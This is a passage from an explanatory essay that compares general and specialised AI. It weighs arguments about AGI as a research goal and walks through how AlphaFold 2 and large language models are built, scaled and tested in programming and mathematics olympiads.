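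The question didn't ask respondents to choose between general and narrow AI, so the result doesn't show a preference for narrow AI. Someone who builds general-purpose models carefully or someone who builds medical scanners could pick the first answer. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 70% opposed pausing research until safety mechanisms are in place, and that 82% wanted public control of any AGI that private companies develop. Most of these researchers apparently wanted the work to continue, but under conditions.

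The survey's questions about reasoning give the most direct evidence on narrow and general aims. About 89% of those who answered considered it valuable or essential to focus on human-level reasoning, and about 92% said the same of reasoning in specific domains. Most respondents valued both, which suggests that many researchers don't see the two aims as conflicting.

In the survey's best-known finding, 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. They were judging a method, and they did so before the large improvements of late 2025 and 2026. Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We’re on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* gives the figure as 76% of 475 people, which may overstate how many answered, because respondents chose their own topics. Only slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on robots and other embodied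 systems.

Francesca Rossi, who led the AAAI study, objects to the goal for a different reason. She told Brodsky in *Beyond big models* that people mean different things by AGI, and that if the term implies replacing people, she thinks AI should augment human intelligence instead. Rossi works for IBM, which published the interview and sells AI tools to businesses, though the view is also common outside the company. Her objection applies most clearly to OpenAI's charter and Nilsson's test, since both measure success by whether a machine can do someone's job.

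### The argument for adaptable specialists

Goldfeder and colleagues make the most detailed recent case against generality as an aim. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Human intelligence is specialised, so matching people would not make a system general.
2. No single learning or search method is best on every problem, so a truly general system is impossible.
3. Resources are finite, so a system that concentrates on a few tasks will outperform one that spreads itself over many.
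4. Research should therefore aim at systems that adapt quickly to important tasks and become specialists in them.

The claim about people rests partly on evolution. People find walking easy and chess hard because our ancestors needed to walk and did not need to play chess. For computers, chess is easier than walking. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that even Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the best chess player in history, isn't good at chess, since it isn't particularly difficult to write a program that beats him easily, and that he only looks good compared with other people. They add that many animals can do things people can't, such as navigating by echoes.

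Hassabis replied to this argument on social media in December 2025. He said it confused general intelligence with universal intelligence, the ability to act intelligently in every environment a computer could simulate. In his view, brains are general in the same sense as a Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Given enough time, memory and data, he said, a brain could learn anything computable. Elon Musk agreed with him.

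Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people are neither universal nor general in Hassabis's sense. They doubt that brains are equivalent to Turing machines, but say that such equivalence would not change their conclusion, because real people have limited time, memory and attention. People can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems, and they feel general because they can't perceive the rest.

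This answer is correct about the limits of brains, but it sets a standard for "general" that no physical system could meet, since every such system has finite memory and can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. If that makes a system specialised, then a chess engine and a person who can learn chess, French and carpentry are equally specialised, and the word no longer distinguishes anything. The Carlsen example has a different problem, since it is about how well someone plays one game, not the range of things they can do, which is what generality means.

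There is also evidence that people adapt well to tasks that evolution did not prepare them for. Gary Lupyan, a cognitive neuroscientist, pointed out to Scientific American that children now learn programming and calculus, which would have been out of the question for people a few hundred years ago. Lupyan used the example to make a different argument, that intelligence tests reflect the values and conditions of their time and that these children aren't necessarily more intelligent than their ancestors.

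The psychologist Alison Gopnik offers a better argument for specialisation in the same article. She says there is no such thing as general intelligence, because different problems call for abilities that can conflict. For example, the rapid changes in young children's minds let them learn quickly and flexibly but also make them poor long-term planners. If such conflicts are unavoidable, no single mind can be excellent at everything, but one could still be good at most things, which is all that many definitions of AGI require.

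### The no-free-lunch theorem

The claim that no method is best on every problem comes from a theorem that David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. It concerns search, meaning any procedure that tries candidate solutions one at a time and looks for one with a good score. For any two search methods a₁ and a₂:

Σ P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ P(d | f, m, a₂), summed over every function f from X to Y

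- X is a finite set of candidate solutions, and Y is a finite set of possible scores.
- f is one problem, which assigns a score to each candidate.
- m is the number of candidates the method has tried. It never tries the same one twice.
- d is the list of m scores it found, in order.
- P(d | f, m, a) is the probability that method a finds exactly that list on problem f.

The two sums are equal for every possible list of scores. So if every problem counts equally, the two methods have the same average performance by any measure based on the scores they find, and a sophisticated method does no better on average than trying candidates at random.

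Wolpert had published a similar result for learning from examples the year before. Suppose, for example, that a program sees the first three digits of a four-digit sequence of 0s and 1s and has to predict the fourth. There are 16 such sequences. Whatever the first three digits are, one sequence continues with 0 and another with 1. Every prediction rule is therefore right on exactly 8 of the 16, whether it continues the visible pattern or always predicts the opposite.

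Now suppose the only sequences that occur are 0000, 1111, 0101 and 1010. The first rule gets all four right and the second gets all four wrong. One rule now handles both the repeating and the alternating sequences, without a specialist for each. The theorem still holds, but it is no longer useful because the problems that occur are not an equal sample of all possible problems.

Most possible problems have no pattern, but the problems people care about usually do. Of all strings of 0s and 1s of a given length, fewer than one in a thousand have a description more than ten bits shorter than the string itself. For the rest, there is almost nothing to learn except the string. In real problems, by contrast, objects keep moving when nobody is watching, and words usually keep their meanings from one day to the next. A learner that exploits such regularities can do well on a huge range of real tasks,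 though it will do poorly on patternless problems that nobody needs solved.

The theorem therefore supports a weaker claim than the argument needs. It rules out a method that is best on every problem without making assumptions, so any successful learner must suit the problems it meets. Goldfeder and colleagues make a similar point when they write that performance gains require assumptions about the class of problems. But the theorem does not determine how wide that class can be, and "problems that arise in human life" may be narrow enough. The theorem also applies equally to specialists, since a protein-folding program does no better than random guessing when its performance is averaged equally over every possible problem.

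The theorem also does not rule out every definition that covers all computable tasks. Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence gives simple environments far more weight than complex ones, so the theorem's assumption of equal weighting does not hold, and some agents score higher than others. Another objection in the paper, that no finite agent could be strong in every computable environment, is true, but an aim can guide research without anyone fully achieving it. For example, engineers make engines more efficient even though no engine can turn all its heat into work.

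### Whether finite resources favour specialists

Goldfeder and colleagues also make an argument that doesn't depend on the theorem. If a system divides a fixed amount of energy among more and more tasks, the amount for each task approaches zero. They find the same pressure in nature, where a generalist organism never has the ideal traits for any one environment, and in markets, where firms that perform too poorly disappear. In machine learning, training on several tasks at once can make a model worse at some of them, which researchers call negative transfer.

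Tasks overlap, but dividing the budget in this way assumes that each one needs its own share. Suppose each of ten tasks needs 100 units of training, and 60 of those units go to skills that all ten share, such as reading or arithmetic. Ten specialists would need 1,000 units. One generalist could learn the shared skills once and then the rest of each task, for 60 + 10 × 40 = 460 units. With only 100 units, the generalist would have 4 left for the rest of each task, while a specialist would have 40. A specialist therefore does better at its own task when the two have equal budgets, but if someone wants all ten tasks done, a generalist needs less than half as much training as ten specialists.

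So the premise holds when budgets are equal, but they rarely are. A company can spread the cost of a general-purpose model over millions of customers who want different things, while the cost of a protein model falls on the few who need protein structures. The general-purpose model may then have a larger budget even for the specialized model's own task. Whether specialized models do better under real conditions has to be tested, and the answer differs between tasks.

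The paper concedes two points that further weaken this premise. Learning several tasks together can help when they share structure, and a general system might match a specialist if it specialises internally, for example by sending different queries to different parts of the model. But someone who uses such a system to translate a contract and identify a rash is still using one general system, even if different parts of it handle the two tasks.

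AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, is the paper's main example of what specialised AI can do, and a strong one. DeepMind designed and trained it for one scientific task, and it set a new standard for accuracy, which shows that some extremely valuable work doesn't require generality. Keep The Future Human, a website that argues against building AGI, makes the much bigger claim that specialised "tool AI" could provide almost everything people want. AlphaFold's success doesn't establish that, because protein folding has an unusually clear target and a large public archive of known answers, while much ordinary work, such as running a small business, has neither.

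### Adaptation as an alternative aim

Goldfeder and colleagues instead propose Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence as the goal. A system would qualify if it could adapt to exceed people at any task they can do, and to perform useful tasks they can't. Progress would be measured by how quickly it acquires new skills. They think that no single kind of model will be enough, and that different systems should handle tasks as different as folding proteins and folding laundry.

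This is a broad goal for an argument against generality. It covers every human task, including the physical ones that Hassabis leaves out, and more. Unlike most AGI definitions, it requires the learning process to be broad but allows each resulting system to be narrow. AlphaZero's learning method already works this way on a small scale, producing a separate player for each board game. The dispute is therefore mostly about whether to deliver general ability as one model or as a method for producing many, and a laboratory could pursue either under the name of AGI.

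The new goal also has trouble meeting the standards that the paper sets for others. Goldfeder and colleagues reject OpenAI's definition because nobody could assess it without an ever-growing set of tests. But a tester who measures speed of adaptation also has to choose the tasks. One system might learn chess in an hour and French in a year, and another might do the reverse, so ranking them requires deciding how much chess and French matter. The paper limits the goal to tasks with "utility" but doesn't define the word. Speed of adaptation is still worth measuring, especially for anyone who expects to meet new tasks.

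### Agüera y Arcas on language

Agüera y Arcas told Musser that language is "AGI-complete", which is a stronger claim than that next-word prediction requires knowledge of the world. The term is an analogy with problems in computer science whose solution would also solve a whole class of others. Once a model can use language, users can ask it to do any task they can describe.

One objection is that language doesn't work like this in people. Brain damage can destroy someone's ability to speak or understand words but leave them able to do mathematics, play chess and compose music. Agüera y Arcas accepts this but thinks language models are different, because they have no clean separation between linguistic ability and reasoning.

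His argument does weaken the case for specialists. Next-word prediction could produce such broad systems because so many tasks leave traces in text. Equal division of a budget leaves out this shared structure. However, a system that can be asked to do anything won't necessarily do it well. Scientific American's *Building Intelligent Machines Helps Us Learn How Our Brain Works* treats language as the one piece of AGI that these models have unequivocally solved. It notes that their knowledge is frozen after training, so they fail Ben Goertzel's "robot college student test", which requires a machine to go through college and learn as a student does. Goertzel has since used Astra, and told Musser that it does nothing he couldn't do himself, only faster. That is a high standard, since few employees can do everything Goertzel can. It does suggest that language gives a model access to most tasks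 that people can write down, and perhaps less to those that require months of learning on the job.

### Whether the field needs AGI as its goal

Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object to AGI as a goal, whether or not anyone can reach it. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), they describe six traps that talk of AGI makes worse. People assume an agreement about the goal that doesn't exist. Vague goals encourage bad science because vague claims are hard to test. Researchers treat choices about values as purely technical. A goal can win through money and luck rather than merit. The word "general" lets people postpone decisions about what a system is for. Finally, the discussion excludes communities and disciplines that should help choose the goals. They recommend pursuing several specific goals at once and including a wider group of people in setting them.

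Critics are right that there is no agreement about AGI. Agüera y Arcas thinks it arrived with early language models, and Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes a recent invited Comment in Nature in which four San Diego academics argue that it is here now. Many others think it is years away. Arseny Moskvichev, an engineer and computer scientist, told Science News that because the goal is so poorly defined, researchers have no roadmap and no reliable way to tell when they have succeeded. In the same article, Ben Recht of the University of California, Berkeley, doubts that it matters whether models are generally intelligent, since people can find them useful either way.

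The recommendation to prefer specific goals is harder to assess. Next-word prediction was a specific goal, which supports the recommendation. But pursuing it also meant spending enormous sums without knowing what products would result, and a company whose charter promised AGI was more likely to do that than one that wanted a better speech recogniser. A vague goal can attract funding for work that no specific goal would justify. It can also draw money and people away from everything else, which is why Goldfeder and colleagues, who otherwise share little with this critique, complain that one kind of model now dominates research and narrows the search for others.

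The decisions that developers postpone matter most to the people who use their systems. A team building an eye-disease detector can't finish it without deciding how many missed cases are acceptable. A company training a general-purpose model never has to make that decision, so the hospital that installs the model must make it instead, even though it may know little about how the model fails.

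## How specialised and general systems are built

A team building a system for one known task can design the data, the network and the training score around that task. A team building a general system needs a training task that exercises many abilities at once, and then has to find and fix whatever the system does badly. AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's protein-structure program, is a well-documented narrow project. Companies seldom publish everything about their general-purpose models, but the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence released its data, code and intermediate results along with *K2-Horizon* (2026), an account of six language models.

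### AlphaFold 2 from problem to blind test

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes a program that takes the sequence of amino acids as input and predicts the positions of the protein's atoms. Predicting structure from sequence had been an open problem for more than 50 years. Biologists knew billions of sequences but had worked out the structures of only about 100,000 unique proteins, because a single structure can take months or years of laboratory work.

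The AlphaFold team took its training examples from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of protein structures determined in laboratories. AlphaFold also uses evolutionary clues about which parts of a protein are close together. When two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often goes with a compensating mutation in the other, and comparing related proteins from different species can reveal these pairs. AlphaFold therefore searches databases for relatives of the protein and lines up their sequences in a table. The team built one of these databases, which has 2.2 billion sequences in about 66 million families.

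The archive was still small for training a neural network, so the team supplemented it with predicted structures. An early version of AlphaFold predicted structures for about 356,000 other sequences, and the team kept the predictions with the highest confidence scores. The team then trained a new network from scratch, drawing three-quarters of the examples from these predictions and a quarter from the archive.

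The network also has geometry built into it. Its first stage maintains the table of related sequences and a second table with an entry for every pair of amino acids. These entries have to be consistent. If A is close to B and B is close to C, A cannot be far from C. The network therefore updates the entry for A and C using the entries that link each of them to a third amino acid. The second stage treats every amino acid as a rigid object with a position and an orientation. All of them start at the same point, and the network moves them into place over several rounds. Its calculations do not depend on which way the whole protein is facing, so it does not have to learn that rotating a protein leaves its structure unchanged.

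Training reduces a number called the loss, which measures how wrong the output is. AlphaFold's main loss has roughly this form:

FAPE = average over k and i of min(c, |xᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ − yᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾|)

- FAPE stands for frame-aligned point error.
- k is one amino acid, whose position and orientation serve as a viewpoint.
- xᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ is the predicted position of atom i, measured from the predicted viewpoint k.
- yᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ is the true position of the same atom, measured from the true viewpoint k.
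- c is a cap, which prevents a few badly misplaced atoms from dominating the average.

Measuring from oriented viewpoints penalises a protein's mirror image, which would be biologically wrong. Distances between atoms alone could not rule it out, because they are the same in the protein and its mirror image. The team also added several smaller losses. One trains the network to fill in hidden parts of the sequence table, a technique from the language model BERT.

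The team then entered CASP, a contest to predict protein structures that laboratories have solved but not yet published, so contestants can't tune their programs to the answers. In 2020, AlphaFold's median error along the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, while the next best method's was 2.8. *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates*, a review of smell and taste receptors, gives the contest's summed scores as 244.0 for AlphaFold and 92.1 for the runner-up. Having one task also made it easier to find the program's limits. Jumper and colleagues report that accuracy drops substantially when the alignment has fewer than about 30 related sequences, and that the program is much weaker on proteins whose shape depends mainly on contact with other chains.

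### Pretraining a general-purpose model

Language models start from a task that nobody wants done for its own sake. Engineers divide text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and train the model to predict each token from the ones before it. The loss is:

L = −(1/n) Σ log P(uᵢ | uᵢ₋ₖ, …, uᵢ₋₁; Θ), summed over i from 1 to n

- n is the number of tokens in the training text, and uᵢ is the token at position i.
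- k is the number of earlier tokens the model can see.
- Θ is the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.
- P is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) gives the same objective as a quantity to maximise, without the minus sign or the average. With the minus sign and natural logarithms, a token that the model gave a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the sum, and one it gave 0.01 adds 4.6. Nobody has to label anything, because the correct token is already in the text.

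The K2 Team trained its largest model on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics, scientific papers and text in many languages. It also generated roughly 10 trillion tokens of synthetic text for pretraining. The team chose the mixture by predicting how a full-sized model trained on it would score on benchmarks, which led to a larger share of web text. People's choice of tasks therefore influenced what the model learned even at this stage. The team then trained the model on a further 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully selected material, including long documents and records of AI agents using tools.

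### Post-training, checkable tasks and the harness

A pretrained model continues text, so it may continue a question with more questions. In supervised fine-tuning, engineers train it on examples of the behaviour they want. In preference tuning, people or another model compare answers, and training makes the preferred kind of answer more likely. Van Duijn and colleagues note that this can worsen other abilities, such as recalling facts, an effect researchers call the alignment tax.

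Reinforcement learning has become a much larger part of the process. The model attempts a task, something checks the result, and training makes successful behaviour more likely. Suppose the model tries a programming problem 16 times and 4 programs pass the tests. If a pass earns 1 and a failure earns 0, the average score is 0.25. In the simplest version, training weights each attempt by its distance from that average, so it reinforces each success with a weight of 0.75 and discourages each failure with a weight of 0.25. If all 16 pass or all 16 fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the attempts.

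Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes this method at scale. Each training step used 1,568 tasks, with 16 attempts at each, drawn from coding, general office work, visual tasks and cybersecurity. The developers discarded a task's attempts if all 16 passed or all 16 failed. They also used AI graders to compare solutions that passed the same tests, and rewarded the shorter or better ones more. The larger model's score on a software-engineering benchmark rose from 58.4 to 72.6 during this training, which cost $2.6 million.

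Laboratories combine the tasks in different ways. Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a single training stage that mixes all its environments, from mathematics and web search to office work and safety. The K2 Team instead trained five copies of its largest model, one each for search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning, and instruction following combined with declining to answer when appropriate. Merging the five experts' parameters into one model took a few minutes and preserved most of each expert's gains. A general-purpose model can therefore be built partly from specialists, though these specialists all began as copies of the same broad model.

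The harness lets the finished model carry out longer jobs. It sends the model a prompt, runs any tool the model calls, adds the result to the prompt and repeats. A model can become too dependent on one harness. After merging its experts, the K2 Team found that the resulting model handled unfamiliar harness formats poorly, so it trained the model further on examples of those formats. Nvidia and Xiaomi varied the harness during reinforcement learning to avoid the same problem.

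### The scaling law of 2022

Pretraining can cost tens of millions of dollars, so developers want to know the result in advance. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted a formula to their losses:

L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

- N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens.
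- E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data, because text is partly unpredictable. They estimated it at 1.69.
- A/Nᵃ is the extra loss from the model's limited size, with A = 406.4 and a = 0.34.
- B/Dᵇ is the extra loss from limited training, with B = 410.7 and b = 0.28.

Chinchilla, which Hoffmann and colleagues built to test their conclusions, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives it a loss of 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16, or about 1.94, which corresponds to the average uncertainty of a choice among roughly seven equally likely tokens. DeepMind's earlier Gopher had four times as many parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens, and the formula gives it a loss of 1.99. Chinchilla used about the same training compute as Gopher and did better on a large range of tasks, including an exam-style benchmark on which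 it scored more than seven percentage points higher.

The lesson at the time was to increase model size and training data together, with about 20 tokens per parameter. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains that this ratio stays nearly constant because the scaling law's two exponents are nearly equal. The ratio minimises loss for a given training budget but does not account for the cost of running the model afterwards. Because small models are cheaper to run, developers now often train them on far more text. Meta trained its 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on almost 1,900 tokens per parameter, and the K2 Team trained its 7-billion-parameter model on over 3,000.

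The constants aren't universal either. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted the formula to results from another collection of web text. With those constants, the formula predicts a loss of about 2.02 for a model with Chinchilla's dimensions. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the formula's predictions got worse as the gap in size grew between the small runs used to fit it and the large runs being predicted. The formula also has no term for reinforcement learning or for the computation a model uses to work on a problem after training, both of which have become important. The broader finding that more compute predictably lowers the pretraining loss has held up better than the formula itself. But the loss is an average over all the text, so developers can't tell from it which tasks a model will be able to do.

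### The two projects compared

Training takes six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter per token, by a common rule of thumb. The K2 Team's largest model has 376 billion parameters, excluding those that convert tokens to and from numbers, but uses only about 23.6 billion for each token. Its main pretraining run therefore took roughly 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, at least 200 times the compute used to train one AlphaFold 2 network.

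| | AlphaFold 2 | K2-Horizon's largest model |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the tasks? | The team, before it starts | The team for benchmarks and post-training; users afterwards |
| Source of data | Measured structures, related sequences and the program's own confident predictions | Web text, code, papers, synthetic text and attempts at checkable tasks |
| Built-in domain knowledge | Protein geometry and evolution, in the network and its inputs | Little in the network; much in the choice of data, environments and graders |
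| Compute | 128 processor cores for about 11 days, under 10²² FLOP | About 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP before mid-training and post-training |
| Team | 34 authors, with specialists in machine learning and biology | A large-model team covering data, infrastructure, training, evaluation and safety |
| Unit of progress | Error in atomic positions on unseen proteins | Prediction loss, then scores on a changing set of benchmarks |

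The contrast in the domain knowledge row is easy to overstate. The K2 Team built very little subject knowledge into its network, but used a great deal of it to decide which texts to collect or generate and what counts as a good answer. AlphaFold, though specialised, relies heavily on attention, a mechanism that became successful in language processing and lets a network weigh which parts of its input matter to each other.

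### What AGI researchers tried before

For decades, people who wanted to build general intelligence mostly tried to design its parts. John Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom began Soar in the early 1980s, building on some ideas from the General Problem Solver. Soar is a cognitive architecture, a fixed set of memories and procedures meant to support any kind of thinking. If-then rules propose possible actions and rank them. When the rules fail to settle on an action, Soar creates a subgoal of choosing one, then stores the solution as a new rule so that it doesn't solve the same problem again. Although the architecture was general, people still had to supply knowledge about particular tasks. A version that flew simulated military aircraft in the 1990s needed thousands of handwritten rules.

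Pei Wang designed NARS (Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System) on the assumption that an intelligent system never has enough knowledge or time. NARS gives every belief a frequency f = w⁺/w and a confidence c = w/(w + k), where w is the amount of evidence, w⁺ is the part in favour, and k is a constant, often 1. With k = 1, if 8 of 10 observed swans are white, f is 0.8 and c is 0.91. If 80 of 100 are white, f is still 0.8 but c rises to 0.99. The system can revise any belief as evidence arrives, and it spends its limited time on whatever seems most important. OpenCog, which Ben Goertzel and colleagues launched in 2008, stored knowledge in one shared network and applied several methods to it, including probabilistic logic and an evolutionary search for programs. They hoped that when one method got stuck, another would help.

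AIXI, which Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, is a mathematical definition of an ideal agent. In a simplified notation, it chooses its next action like this:

action = the a that maximises Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)) × V(q, a), summed over every program q that fits the history so far

- q is a computer program that might be generating the agent's observations and rewards.
- ℓ(q) is the length of the program in bits, so shorter explanations count for more.
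- V(q, a) is the total reward the agent would collect, up to a fixed horizon, if q were the true environment and it took action a now and then kept following this rule.

Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence measure uses nearly the same weighting, so AIXI is in effect the agent designed to score highest on it. No computer can run AIXI, because that would require checking every possible program, including ones that never finish. Joel Veness and colleagues built an approximation that learned to play tic-tac-toe, a simple form of poker and a simplified Pac-Man from experience. This was impressive for a single method, but these games are far simpler than an office job.

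Large-scale pretraining displaced these programmes for several reasons. Models could learn from text the everyday knowledge that people had to enter by hand into cognitive architectures. Training repeated the same calculation billions of times, which suited the chips that companies could buy. Laboratories could also use scaling laws to tell investors roughly how much more spending would reduce prediction loss, while nobody could say how much OpenCog would improve with ten times the budget. And the products were useful long before they had the kind of intelligence the older researchers meant.

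That doesn't prove the older ideas wrong, since nobody tested them with comparable resources. A modern harness with a memory, tools and a repeated cycle of choosing and acting looks rather like a cognitive architecture with a language model in the middle. NARS requires a system to keep learning while it works, and models with frozen parameters still do this poorly.

### The bitter lesson and its scope

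Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* that researchers repeatedly build their own understanding of a subject into their programs, which is satisfying and helps at first, but that progress eventually stalls and methods that make better use of growing computing power overtake these programs. He named search and learning as the two methods that scale with computing power. In chess, programs that searched enormous numbers of positions beat those that relied on human ideas about good play. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat those built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract.

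The essay's examples don't support general systems over narrow ones, though people sometimes read it that way. Chess programs and speech recognisers are narrow however their builders make them. The lesson counts against hand-coding knowledge of a domain, and a team can avoid that while working on only one domain. Goldfeder and colleagues make this distinction in defending specialisation. They expect that builders of protein-folding systems will need to know less and less about proteins, but that the systems will still benefit from focusing on proteins.

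AlphaFold 2 fits Sutton's lesson poorly because its team built in so much geometry. Jumper and colleagues credit these choices with letting the network learn far more efficiently from limited data. They also avoided handcrafting where they could. For example, AlphaFold models hydrogen bonds well without any rule for scoring them. Built-in knowledge is most valuable when data is scarce, and there are not another hundred thousand measured protein structures to train on. But Sutton's claim is about the long run, and the next version was closer to his view. In AlphaFold 3 (2024), DeepMind replaced the stage that moved rigid amino acids with a more generic one that works directly on atom positions, and dropped the special treatment of rotations, though it kept the triangle updates.

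### From AlphaGo to MuZero

AlphaZero, whose single learning method produced a separate player for each board game, belongs to a series of DeepMind programs. Over about four years, the company removed one kind of human knowledge after another:

- AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, first learned to imitate moves from some 30 million positions in human games and then improved by playing itself. Its inputs included features that people had designed for Go.
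- AlphaGo Zero (2017) used no human games. It started from random play and the rules, and beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to 0.
- AlphaZero (2017) removed the remaining adjustments for Go and applied the same method to chess and shogi.
- MuZero (2019) no longer needed the rules for looking ahead. It learned its own model of how a game responds to moves, predicting only what matters for choosing one. It matched AlphaZero at the three board games and set a new record on a collection of 57 Atari video games.

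Game-playing research eventually produced one method that could master both Go and Pac-Man, though each trained network still played only one game. People still had to supply a score and a simulator in which the program could play millions of games cheaply. Most jobs have neither, which helps explain why this work didn't lead directly to a general assistant. Reinforcement learning for language models applies a similar idea to the parts of ordinary work that a program can check, and it starts from a model that has already learned a great deal about the task.

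### Pretraining on a single domain

Some recent projects use the methods of general-purpose models within one field. The Arc Institute's Evo 2 (2025) is a 40-billion-parameter model that predicts the next letter of DNA, trained on about 9 trillion letters from bacteria, plants, animals and other forms of life. Researchers can estimate whether a mutation is harmful by checking how much it lowers the probability the model assigns to the sequence, even though the training data included no labelled examples of harmful mutations. They can also use the model to write new DNA. Training it took about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the usual rule of thumb, much the same as pretraining the K2 Team's largest language model, so a system confined to one field can require as much compute as a general-purpose one.

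DeepMind's AlphaGenome, announced in 2025 and described in *Nature* in 2026, is closer to AlphaFold. It learns from laboratory measurements and predicts thousands of properties of a stretch of DNA up to a million letters long, such as how active its genes are in different tissues. In weather forecasting, Microsoft pretrained a single model, Aurora (2025), on more than a million hours of varied weather and climate data, then fine-tuned it separately for air pollution, ocean waves, tropical cyclone paths and detailed weather forecasts.

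Developers can also build a specialised system by fine-tuning a general-purpose language model for one job. Van Duijn and colleagues write that this takes minutes to hours, compared with months for pretraining a large commercial model, and that it often lets a smaller model beat a larger one at the task. A hospital that wants a program to sort referral letters, for example, can fine-tune an existing model instead of building a specialised one from scratch or using a general chatbot unchanged.

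## What happens when specialised and general systems face the same task

Many specialised systems now begin as general-purpose models, so comparing the two kinds often means comparing one general-purpose model with a modified copy of another. Contests, such as the annual ones in programming and mathematics, provide some of the best evidence because the problems are new and every entrant gets the same ones.

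### Competitive programming

The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) sets school students six programming problems over two days. Each problem is worth 100 points, with partial credit for solving easier versions called subtasks. Students may submit up to 50 programs per problem. OpenAI entered its o1-ioi system in 2024, and the company's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares it with o3, a later and more general model.

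OpenAI made o1-ioi by training o1, a general reasoning model, with further reinforcement learning on programming problems. Engineers also designed a procedure for choosing what to submit. The system wrote 10,000 programs for each subtask, ran them on test inputs it had generated, and grouped the programs that gave the same outputs. It then scored the groups and submitted programs from the best ones, starting with the hardest subtasks. In the live contest it scored 213 points out of 600, at the 49th percentile. Fifty programs picked at random would have scored 156 on average, so the procedure added nearly 60 points.

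For o3, OpenAI used a much simpler method. It sampled 1,024 programs per problem and submitted the 50 on which the model had spent the most computation. These submissions scored 395.64, above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. In training, o3 had learned to write a slow but reliable program and check a faster one against it, which did some of what the engineers' procedure had done.

Specialisation raised o1's rating on the contest site Codeforces. The general model was rated 1673, extra training on code raised this to 1807, and the full selection procedure raised it to 2214. But an early version of o3, which OpenAI had trained with still more reinforcement learning, reached 2724 without any such procedure.

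The two systems differed in more than specialisation. OpenAI trained o3 with far more compute than o1, and it ran o3 on the olympiad problems after the contest, using a version with newer training data. The company says the data ended before the contest and that a search found no copies of the problems. It did not report a score for o3 with the hand-made procedure. The result therefore shows a newer general model beating an older specialised one, which matters to a customer choosing between them but does not show how much specialisation would have added to o3.

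OpenAI did not train a model for the 2025 informatics olympiad. Its group of general-purpose models finished behind only five of the 330 human contestants, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score*, and the best of these models had just reached gold-medal level in mathematics too. OpenAI's general-purpose models then solved all 12 problems at that year's world programming finals for university teams, where the best human team solved 11. Mostafa Rohaninejad of OpenAI said the models did this without a harness designed for the contest (quoted in Willison, 2025).

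Nvidia researchers measured the effect of specialisation by testing the same models before and after it. In *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on worked programming solutions and then with reinforcement learning. Its score on the 2025 olympiad, with one attempt per problem, rose from 21.7% to 48.5%. This was slightly higher than the 45.5% scored by Nvidia's unmodified large model, which has 18 times as many parameters. Training the large model on worked solutions raised its score only to 50.7%. Other general-purpose models had written these solutions, and the specialised large model still scored lower than they did on single attempts. It reached 59.4% when it learned from GLM-5.2, which itself scored 66.0%.

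With many attempts and feedback from the judges, the large specialist did far better. During the 2026 olympiad it scored 535.4, while the best human contestant scored 498.27. The organisers did not supervise the run, and the system used up to 760 GPUs, so Ficek and colleagues caution against reading it as an equal-resource comparison. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Humanize Olympiad Agents*, then reported a perfect 600 on the same problems for two general-purpose models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. Their harness has one session write a program and another review it. They submitted the programs to Codeforces instead of running live, so this comparison is not equal either, but it suggests that a good harness can replace specialised training.

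### Olympiad mathematics

Contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) write proofs for six problems worth seven points each. In 2024, Google DeepMind attempted the problems with two specialised systems. AlphaProof combined a language model with AlphaZero's learning method and wrote proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. AlphaGeometry 2 used a language model to guide a program that reasons about geometry. After people translated the problems into formal language, the systems solved four of them and missed gold by one point. Popular Science's *Human teens beat AI at an international math competition* notes that the systems needed two to three days of computation, whereas students get 4.5 hours per session.

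A year later, Google and OpenAI each solved five problems within the time limit, using language models that wrote ordinary mathematical prose.

| Year | System | Kind | Score out of 42 | Who graded it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | Specialised | 28 | Two mathematicians, for Google |
| 2025 | Gemini Deep Think | General, with extra mathematical material | 35 | IMO coordinators |
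| 2025 | OpenAI's experimental model | General | 35 | Three former medallists, for OpenAI |
| 2026 | Nvidia's Nemotron system | One general model and two specialised copies | 30 | IMO graders |
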